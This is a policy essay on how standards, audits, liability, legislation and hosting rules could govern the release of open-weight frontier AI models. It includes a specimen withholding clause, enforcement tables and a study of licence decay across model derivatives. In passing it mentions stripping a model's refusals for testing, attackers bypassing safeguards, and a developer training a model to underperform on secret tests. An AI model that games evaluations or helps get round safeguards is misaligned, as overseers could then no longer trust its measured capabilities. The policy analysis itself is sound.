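NIST's newer drafts cover how to describe and measure models. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports that one offers templates for public documents about datasets and models. NIST took comments on it until 16 September 2026. If every developer filled in the same fields, readers could compare models and notice what a developer had left out.

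NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) could also help with performance requirements. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST has begun to use for advanced AI. NIST opened a consultation on the draft on 24 November, asking how to measure uplift. Comments close on 22 February 2027, so a standard written before then would have to choose its own method. Choosing one is difficult because the free tools available to the comparison group can improve during a study, which changes what the result means.

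Automated tests are not yet standardised either. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", and NIST has written elsewhere that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further draft, which helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Custom evaluations suit a hospital choosing software, but a withholding threshold needs a common test, because two developers using different tests cannot show that they meet the same limit.

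### TC260's framework

China's main official text is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator.

The framework treats unreliable safeguards as a problem for closed models as well as open ones, because outsiders cannot easily audit a closed model's safety rules and users cannot adjust them.

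TC260 also calls for grading risk by the setting in which AI is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of use. A developer about to publish weights can measure only the model's level of intelligence, so it would have to guess the setting and scale of use or assume the worst case for both.

华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), describes the framework as non-binding guidance that regulators can nonetheless use to judge companies. The interviewer notes that it prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 also recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on rules for risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security obligations. Such rules could improve how responsible people handle open models but would not stop determined attackers. A Chinese standard for release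 would also need a limit that applies before upload, as DeepSeek's policy does.

### How a formal standard gets agreed

ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC have no known project on when to release a frontier model. A company could be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and still publish a dangerous model if it followed its own procedures. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. General-purpose models fall under a separate part of the AI Act, for which the Code of Practice is used until official standards exist.

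A member usually proposes a new ISO or IEC project, and enough other members have to support it and supply experts. A working group writes a draft, the committee comments, and the group revises the text until no important objection remains or the committee decides to go ahead anyway. National members then have 12 weeks to vote on a near-final draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee makes technical changes after that, members vote again.

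The second condition lets a minority block a draft. If 30 participating members voted and nine of them (30%) opposed the draft, it would fail even though the other 70% were in favour. A withholding threshold that several governments considered unfair to their developers could easily meet that much opposition.

The experts formally represent their countries or speak for themselves, but their employers usually pay for their time and travel. This favours large companies over charities and the volunteers who maintain open-source projects, although Seger and colleagues wanted open-source communities to be central to the work. NIST's procedure is easier to join, since anyone can email a comment. NIST says more than 70 experts commented on the first draft of AI 800-1. But NIST decides what to do with the comments, and other countries get no vote.

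### Keeping up with new models

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 73 days after it released GLM-5.2. At that pace, it would release 15 models in the three years that an ISO standard commonly takes. Even the 90-day comment period for NIST's uplift draft is longer than that gap.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan calls current progress "scattered" and says voluntary guidelines and early laws should converge into widely accepted standards. Three methods could speed this up.

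NIST is already trying the first approach, giving a committee a developed draft at the start. Its documentation templates are the first release in its AI Standards Zero Drafts programme. After the consultation, NIST plans to revise the text and submit it to a standards organisation, according to CADE. This could shorten the drafting but not the voting. It is also more promising for documentation than for withholding, because committee members are less likely to disagree about the fields in a form than about how much risk to accept.

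A formal body can also adopt guidance that an industry already uses. The Linux Foundation's SPDX, a format for listing the components and licences in a piece of software, became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021, ten years after its first version. ISO and IEC let approved outside organisations submit a finished specification for a vote. The Partnership on AI's guidance or Tse and colleagues' framework could provide material for a sharing standard in the same way. But SPDX recorded a practice that companies had already adopted, whereas AI developers have no common practice on withholding models. Developers may also write guidance that favours their own way of releasing models.

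The third method is to leave the fast-changing parts to government AI institutes. A standard could require developers to use "the current version" of a test, and an institute could then replace outdated questions without a new vote. AISI and CAISI have the technical staff for this and have already tested a model together. NIST reports that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has published a list of key practices and open questions.

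China was not among that network's founding members, and TC260 would have little reason to accept a limit that a British or American institute could change on its own. A joint panel that included a Chinese institute would be slower, but it would be more likely to get the standard adopted in China, where developers publish the strongest open models.

TC260 avoids part of the delay by publishing a new edition of its framework every year. It can do so partly because the framework is national guidance and needs no international vote.

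### A specimen clause

The following clause combines the three kinds of requirement. The letters A to D mark values that depend on measurements.

> **Open-weight release of highly capable models**
>
> 1. *Scope.* This clause applies when a developer intends to publish the weights of a general-purpose model that scores at least **A** on the current screening test for hacking or biological weapons. A model that the developer has trained further counts as a new model.
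> 2. *Required tests.* The developer shall test the model without hosting filters, and again with its refusals removed. If the second result is within **B** points of the threshold, the developer shall train the model further for the dangerous task and repeat the test. The test plan shall assume an attacker who can spend at least **C** on computing. Independent testers shall have access to the weights on the developer's machines for at least 30 days and shall report their own results.
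> 3. *Threshold.* The developer shall not publish the weights if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for any result exceeds **D**, which the standard sets separately for each danger.
> 4. *Decision-maker.* A committee within the developer shall decide whether to publish the weights. None of its members may be responsible for selling or launching the model. The committee shall not approve a release if the independent testers find that the model exceeds the threshold.
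> 5. *Record.* The developer shall keep the test plan, all results and the committee's reasons. It shall publish a summary at least 14 days before it publishes the weights.
> 6. *Review date.* The committee shall reconsider a decision to withhold within six months. A named panel of testing institutes shall review the values A to D every three months. This clause expires after two years unless the standards body renews it.

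The panel would review the values every three months, and AISI's lowest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking was four months. The panel would therefore get at least one chance to update the values before open models caught up with the closed models of the previous review. Because the clause would expire, the standards body would have to assess whether it had worked. The body could start from the method NIST sketched in January 2026 for evaluating whether AI standards achieve their goals.

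### Which terms the evidence can supply

| Term | Can a drafter fill it in now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model to test | Yes | Researchers have working methods for removing refusals |
| 30 days of outside testing | Roughly | CAISI took about a month to report on each of the two GLM models |
| A: screening score | Provisionally, for hacking | Tests exist, but models may have memorised some answers |
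| B: distance that triggers further training | No | Few developers have published how much such training adds |
| C: attacker's budget | Provisionally | OpenAI assumed at least $1 million, but real attackers may spend more or less |
| D: withholding threshold | No | It depends on how much harm is tolerable and on how test results relate to harm |
| Decision-maker, record and review dates | Yes | These are choices about procedure |

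Even with its blanks unfilled, the clause could have delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If the model came within the scope, Z.ai would have had to test it afresh, even though it shared a base model with GLM-5.2. If testers had received the weights at the hosted launch on 14 August, they could have finished on 13 September. Z.ai would then have published its summary and waited another 14 days, so the weights could have come out on 27 September at the earliest, 30 days later than they did.

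Whether the weights should have been released at all depends on D, which no current test measures. On ExploitBench, the model scored 54.4% when Z.ai measured progress towards a working attack, but 12.2% when Fasano and colleagues counted completed attacks. A 30% limit would have blocked the model under the first measure and allowed it under the second. The standard therefore has to specify the scoring method and test conditions as well as the limit.

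The standard could let each developer set the missing threshold, as AI 800-1 in effect does. That would get the standard adopted sooner, but would turn its only performance requirement into another process requirement. For hacking, a provisional limit is better because testers can repeat the same attacks on successive models and the panel can correct the figure every three months. The limit should start on the strict side, since the panel can loosen it later.

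The evidence on biological weapons is not precise enough to support even a provisional number. Until researchers agree on how to measure uplift, the clause could instead require the independent testers to state in writing, with reasons, whether the altered model gives novices meaningful help with a step they could not otherwise complete. The committee could not approve the release if the testers said yes or could not tell. Different testers might reach different verdicts, but others could examine their reasons before the upload.

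## Making developers comply

Under the specimen clause, a developer's committee may not approve a release if independent testers find that the model exceeds the threshold. If the committee approves it anyway, the standards body can at most withdraw the developer's certificate. Only customers, courts or governments can take stronger action. The table lists the main means of enforcement, roughly from weakest to strongest.

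| Means | Who checks | What they can see | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published promise | Journalists, researchers and rivals | What the company publishes | Criticism |
| Internal committee | Employees or directors | Potentially everything | A delayed release, if management accepts the decision |
| Outside audit | A firm or institute | Whatever a contract or law lets it see | A bad report |
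| Purchasing or insurance condition | Customers and insurers | Documents they request before signing | A lost sale, a higher premium or no cover |
| Liability | A court, after somebody sues | Internal documents the court orders the company to produce | Compensation |
| Fine | A regulator or attorney general | Reports the law requires, and more in an investigation | A payment |
| Licence or power to block | A government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand before release | No release |

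Most of these measures take effect after a release. The prospect of a fine or lawsuit can deter a developer beforehand, but neither can undo the release of a model's weights.

### Published promises

After the Seoul summit of May 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

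They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company scored 60% and 0% on two equally important criteria, and another scored 0% and 40%, the ceiling would be 50%. The ceiling for the real companies was 51%, so they could have improved a great deal just by copying one another.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
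|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Copying would help least with risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions, so an outsider could not tell whether a release had broken a company's promise.

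The frameworks also left companies a lot of discretion. Many used the phrase "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a release. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across companies. Some companies had already weakened their commitments without clear justification.

These scores measure documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues mainly checked whether a commitment was present, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They also think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The results cover policies from 2025, so they exclude DeepSeek's, which appeared a year later.

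### Committees inside the company

An internal committee, such as DeepSeek's, can read test results that outsiders will not see, and it can act before the company uploads the model. But its members usually depend on the company for their salaries, and the company can overrule or replace them.

Few companies had built much protection against this. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A standard could give the committee a veto that the chief executive cannot override and require the committee to report to the board. An outsider would still need access to the committee's records to know whether it had used the veto.

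### Outside audits

A tester measures what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules. For an open-weight release, the auditor would need the test plan, the logs and the committee's reasons, and would need to question the staff who ran the tests. Someone independent would also need the weights to repeat the most important tests.

Developers normally pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to please them. Concordia AI's fee for assessing DeepSeek's model did not depend on the result, but DeepSeek had chosen to commission the assessment, and a less confident company could choose not to. A law that makes audits compulsory removes that choice, though it may still let the company pick a lenient auditor.

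Illinois has passed the first state law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. A federal draft would require them every six months, according to the summary site Your AI Reference (2026).

Both intervals are too long for the pace of releases. If Z.ai kept releasing models at the rate of its two GLM releases in 2026, it would publish five between annual audits. An annual audit can establish whether a company generally follows its procedures, but it may not examine a particular release until months after people have downloaded the weights. A sharing standard would also need to require a shorter audit before each high-risk upload.

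### Buyers and insurers

A large customer can, without any new law, refuse to buy from a developer that does not follow a standard. Card companies such as Visa have long enforced a private security standard this way, through their contracts with the banks that serve shops.

Open weights make it harder for customers to pressure developers into complying, because people can use the model without buying anything from its developer. A hospital could still require its hosting company to offer only models that comply. Z.ai and Moonshot also sell hosted access to their own models, so they would lose some business if many customers set the same requirement.

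Governments are also large customers, but they may use their purchasing power for purposes other than enforcing these standards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

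Insurers have a more direct interest in safety, since they pay when something goes wrong. In the 1890s, American insurers supported the laboratory now known as UL, which tests electrical products. An AI insurer could similarly charge less to developers whose models pass independent worst-case tests. But a developer only needs insurance against losses that a court could make it pay for, and no insurer could cover the cost of a pandemic. Insurance is better suited to smaller harms, such as a cyberattack on a few companies, and it only helps if developers are liable for them.

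### Liability

In the United States, a person who sues a developer for negligence generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. The judge Learned Hand proposed a famous test of reasonable care in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a round of worst-case testing costs $3 million and would reduce the chance of a $5 billion cyberattack by one in 1,000. The expected benefit is $5 million, so skipping the tests would be negligent. If the reduction were one in 10,000, the benefit would be only $500,000 and skipping them would not be.

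Courts rarely have such figures, and a standard can partly replace them. A developer that skipped a test its industry had agreed on would have to explain why. Following the standard would be good evidence of care, though not a complete defence. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, although most tug owners did not supply radios at the time.

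Causation is the hardest part of a case about open weights. The attacker may be anonymous and may have used a copy that someone else altered. If the copy ran privately, the developer has no logs that could connect it to the attack. A court could also decide that the attacker's deliberate crime, rather than the release, was the legal cause of the harm. Even if the victims win, a company worth $50 million can pay at most 1% of the losses from a $5 billion attack.

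The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving negligence. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. However, it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers model weights that a company gives away partly to attract paying customers.

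### How law gives a standard force

A legislature can require companies to follow a named standard. It can also keep the standard voluntary but reward companies that follow it, as the EU does by presuming that they meet the law's requirements. Or it can require companies to keep promises they wrote themselves, as California does. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

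| Measure | Status | What developers do | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual audits from 2028 | No |
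| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, in principle |
| US testing framework | In use since August 2026, but unpublished | Give the government early access, voluntarily | Not formally |

### The state laws

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whether they host their models or publish the weights. These developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment before deploying a new frontier model. The law also protects whistleblowers, which matters because an employee may be the only person who knows that the company skipped a test.

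Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a company violates its own framework. This gives companies a new reason to keep their promises vague. A company that says it "may consider" a delay keeps its word even if it considers one only briefly, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. A detailed sharing standard would help. SB 53 already requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and a developer that adopted the sharing standard would be making a promise that an auditor could check.

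The RAISE Act also covers developers with revenue above $500 million, and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. A developer can therefore publish the weights of a dangerous model and still comply with these state laws, if it has assessed the model and described the danger accurately.

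The fines are also small. A developer that cared only about money would break a rule whenever

gain from the breach > chance of getting caught × fine

Suppose a company would earn an extra $20 million by skipping a month of testing and has a 50% chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $40 million to deter it. Real companies also care about their reputations and about the harm they might cause, but a $1 million fine adds little to those concerns. That fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

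### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is somewhat more lenient towards open models than hosted ones. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers are exempt from these duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

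The exemption for open models ends once a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether the models are open or hosted.

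The Commission can ask for documents, demand access to a model and run its own evaluation. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the example above, a company with a turnover of $2 billion could face a $60 million fine, enough to make skipping the tests unprofitable. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

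However, the Act does not require permission before release. Developers that sign the Code of Practice commit to proceeding only if they judge the systemic risk acceptable, but they need only give the Commission their safety report by the time the model goes on the market. The Commission can still order changes to a hosted model after reading the report, but an open-weight model's weights may already be public by then. A recall order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it would not remove those already downloaded. The EU could fix this by requiring the report a few weeks before any open-weight release of a model with systemic risk.

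Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open models, declined to sign in July 2025. It still had to comply with the Act but could choose another way to show that it did.

### The US testing framework

American federal policy is instead stricter with closed models than with open ones. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

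Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), several people briefed on the meetings said the framework defined a covered model as closed-source and excluded open models. It also stated that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that open-weight models were exempt, but that officials had told the companies they were considering including them.

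Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a report in *WIRED* that the White House was preparing to add open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models it covered. The framework therefore left out open-weight models when it began, and the government has not published a text confirming any later change. The executive order does not exclude these models, so the White House could add them without a new order.

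Because of the exclusion, a company that planned to host a model with strong hacking abilities could avoid up to 30 days of review by publishing the weights instead, a choice it could not reverse. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to save a month, but those already planning to publish would miss the tests that matter most for their models. Even a wider framework would depend on cooperation, which Axios did not expect from Chinese developers in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

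A secret threshold makes compliance harder too. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer needs to know roughly where the threshold is to plan a release, and outsiders need to know it to judge whether the government treats companies alike. There are still reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them.

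### When the government blocked two models

The US government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

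The government feared that attackers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could use to check the company's account.

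Bove reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities access to its frontier models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of techniques that bypass safeguards.

OpenAI soon faced a similar request from the government. It complied on 26 June by limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article, also by Conner, argues that such a programme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

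The legal basis for anything more formal is doubtful. Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need existing statutory authority or a new law, and that courts would quickly block an attempt that had neither. The two companies cooperated anyway, perhaps because a court case could have taken longer than the restrictions lasted.

A mistaken order against a hosted model does harm but can be reversed. Anthropic's customers lost access for 18 days and then got it back. The same order would have been nearly useless against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. This is a reason to have the power to block open-weight releases before the weights are uploaded, when a mistaken order would also only delay access.

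### Bills that would let the government block a model

A licensing requirement makes the developer wait for government approval before releasing a model, while a power to block lets the developer go ahead unless the government objects in time. China already requires companies to register many public generative AI services before launch, but that requirement doesn't cover downloadable weights.

In June 2026, the same week as the order against its models, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent safety testing and let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Civil penalties would depend on global revenue and increase for repeat violations, according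 to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Anthropic then privately circulated a bill in Congress that gave the government a narrower power. Politico published the bill on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

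Requiring a court's approval would protect developers from the kind of unexplained order that Anthropic received. But the word "imminent" is a poor fit for open weights. On the day of an upload, the government may know that a model can help people build a weapon but not know of anyone planning to build one. The harm might occur a year later, when no court could do anything about the copies. A better test for open-weight releases would be whether the model exceeds a threshold set in advance, and whether a court could still prevent the harm if it waited.

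The court would also need time. If a developer announced a release and uploaded the weights on the same afternoon, the government could not prepare a case. The specimen clause's 14 days between the published summary and the upload would give the government a chance to ask for a temporary order.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a different approach in June with a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI explains that the draft is meant to attract comments before anyone introduces it as a bill. According to ArcaMax, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to state in published frameworks whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage.

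Your AI Reference puts the penalties at up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, fines for breaking one rule for 41 days would exceed the $40 million needed in the earlier example. Daily fines work well for a hosted service because the provider can stop the penalty by correcting the service. A developer that has published dangerous weights cannot end the breach, so daily fines would only increase the total. None of these accounts describes a power to stop a release.

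The draft would also freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress passed the draft in 2027, the freeze could suspend Illinois's audits before they began. The Center for American Progress calls two later bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address some of the same issues. The center wants any restriction on a model, including an open-weight one, to be disclosed and subject to judicial review.

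A blocking law would probably also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but argue that restricting open release would still be an administrative prior restraint, an order that prevents speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow such orders. Clear criteria and quick access to a judge would probably make the law easier to defend. The executive order's benchmark could be a starting point for the criteria if the government published the threshold. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable mandatory regime would need such a benchmark, although the order itself rules out licensing.

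### A safe harbour in exchange for open weights

A government could reward safe releases instead of punishing dangerous ones. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a legal safe harbour that would protect companies that meet set conditions from liability or penalties under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It would not protect them from lawsuits over harm that a model causes. AI companies have asked Congress for this protection so that they can work together on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models.

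In return, a company that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. The Manhattan Institute mainly wants to give developers an American alternative to Chinese models. It argues that American open releases are too irregular to plan around.

A company would join if the protection were worth more than the sales it would lose. Suppose cooperation against distillation would save a closed developer $300 million a year. The developer would refuse to join if it had to publish its current model and lose $2 billion in sales, but it would join if it could publish last year's model and lose $100 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that leading companies would offer their older models if the rules let them.

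Such models might not achieve the Institute's aim. The best Chinese open models trail the closed leaders by only a few months, so a year-old American model would be well behind them. Developers who wanted the strongest open model would have little reason to switch, though some would still choose the American one because they distrust Chinese suppliers. To compete on ability, a closed company would have to publish a model about three months old, and it would give up far more by doing so than by publishing a year-old one.

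Meta and Amazon already publish open-weight models, so the safe harbour would add little burden for them and might affect the timing of their releases more than the decision to release. It could still improve safety, because they would have to pass an independent evaluation that the state laws do not require. Developers that are outside the United States or do not need to cooperate with competitors could ignore the offer.

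If developers kept their protection when a model failed its evaluation, a closed developer that never wanted to publish could benefit from failing. If they lost it, they would have a reason to press the evaluator for a pass. The rules could avoid both problems by requiring the developer to publish a weaker model that passed. The schedule should also set dates for evaluations rather than uploads.

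The antitrust protection could help a sharing standard in another way. If several competitors agreed not to release a product, a regulator might suspect them of limiting competition, even if their reason was safety. Congress could remove that worry by passing a law that clearly permits developers to follow a common withholding threshold, and it could do so without requiring anyone to publish weights.

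Congress could also protect open-weight developers from lawsuits if they met a standard's testing requirements. This would change little at present, because victims already find it hard to connect an attack to a developer's release. Developers would want the protection only if lawmakers first made such lawsuits easier to win, and it would then leave some victims without compensation. A limited version could protect developers that had tested their models properly, but not those that had hidden a result or released a model above the threshold.

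## Copies, hosting sites and developers who stay outside

Fines, lawsuits and safe harbours work only on a developer that a court or regulator can reach. They do little about a developer that stays outside the standard and publishes a model other developers are withholding, or about the many people who download a published model, alter it and upload the result.

### One developer can undo the restraint of the rest

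Suppose ten developers can each build a model that they should withhold, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing it anyway. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

Each of the ten developers may judge the danger in good faith and still get it wrong one time in ten, but the model becomes public as soon as the most optimistic one publishes it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. To bring the chance that at least one developer wrongly publishes down to 10%, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1%.

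If nine developers adopted a standard that brought each one's chance of publishing to 1%, while a tenth stayed outside at 10%, the chance that at least one would publish would be 18%. If the outsider strongly favoured open release and had a 50% chance of publishing, the overall chance would be 54%, nearly all of it due to the outsider.

Real developers do not decide independently, because they read one another's reports, use some of the same tests and watch what their rivals publish. The table uses invented figures to show how this could change the result.

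| Situation | Each developer's chance of releasing | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| Developers decide independently | 10% | 65% |
| They warn one another about dangers they find | 2% | 18% |
| Half of each one's risk comes from a flaw in a shared test | 10% | 45% |
| They all rely entirely on the same test | 10% | 10% |
| They copy one another's restraint | 5% | 40% |
| They expect rivals to publish and try to be first | 20% | 89% |

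With a single shared test, the developers all reach the same answer, right or wrong. On average one of the ten releases the model, as when they judge independently, but now either all ten release it or none do. This is an improvement because anyone can copy released weights, so ten dangerous releases are not ten times as bad as one. But nobody catches the test's mistakes. Requiring models to pass two independently designed tests would help. If each test missed the danger 10% of the time, both would miss it only 1% of the time.

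Imitation can also add releases after the first, especially under rules like DeepSeek's that compare a new model with the strongest open one.

### What a delay is worth

A standard that can't prevent a release may still postpone it. If each developer's 10% chance applies to one year, its release rate is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 a year. With *n* developers, the average wait for the first release is

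1 / (0.105 × *n*) ≈ 9.5 / *n* years

With ten developers, the average wait is about 11 months. If a standard persuaded five of them to withhold the model entirely, the average wait would roughly double, to about 23 months.

The value of the extra time depends on what defenders do with it. If maintainers fix half of the remaining software flaws every 30 days, as in the earlier example, a four-month delay leaves about 6% of the known flaws open. They would fix half of the flaws in the first month and less than 2% of the original total in the sixth, so the early months are worth the most. Defenders also need access to a capable model, or reports from someone who has it, to know what to fix. A few months would help much less against biological weapons.

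*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which also spreads as files that are easy to copy, and proposes placing controls on chips instead. A developer who ignores a standard still needs chips to train a frontier model. But chip controls would do little about small models that run on ordinary computers, and a government could use the controls for censorship. The paper therefore calls for any use of the controls to be approved by several countries and recorded publicly, and for the controls to expire unless governments renew them.

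### Licence terms disappear from copies

A derivative is a changed copy of a released model, made by someone other than its developer. People fine-tune a model, merge it with another or compress it to run on a laptop, then upload the result for others to change again. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether restrictions on harmful use survive this process.

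Researchers collected details of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found about 1.03 million links between a model and one derived from it. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification. A program searched the licence texts for restrictions and was right on 95% of a checked sample of 200.

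The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. After *h* steps, it was roughly

0.5<sup>*h*/1.31</sup>

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 7% after five.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied. The share was 38% after one step, then rose and fell before dropping to 26% after six steps and 9% after seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the share had fallen below 20% by then. The most common problem was that a model's page had no usable licence information.

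Merging models can also weaken licence terms. Makers gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merged models with both restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of those where all the parents whose licences could be classified were restricted. The difference is small, and the models' ages may explain some of it.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues examined Python packages that depend on packages under the GPL, a strict licence. An index of how restrictive the licences were fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps, then roughly levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to software listing its dependencies in a form that programs can read, whereas altered weights carry no such list. The comparison is loose because the GPL requires people to pass on its terms and does not forbid harmful uses.

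They also simulated rules that Hugging Face could impose. Making derivatives inherit the strictest licence of their parents did not move the horizon when the site enforced the rule for half the models with missing information, because many model families had no licence information to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, moved the horizon to 8.5 steps on average. At 75% enforcement, the average was 19.8 steps, but individual simulations varied widely.

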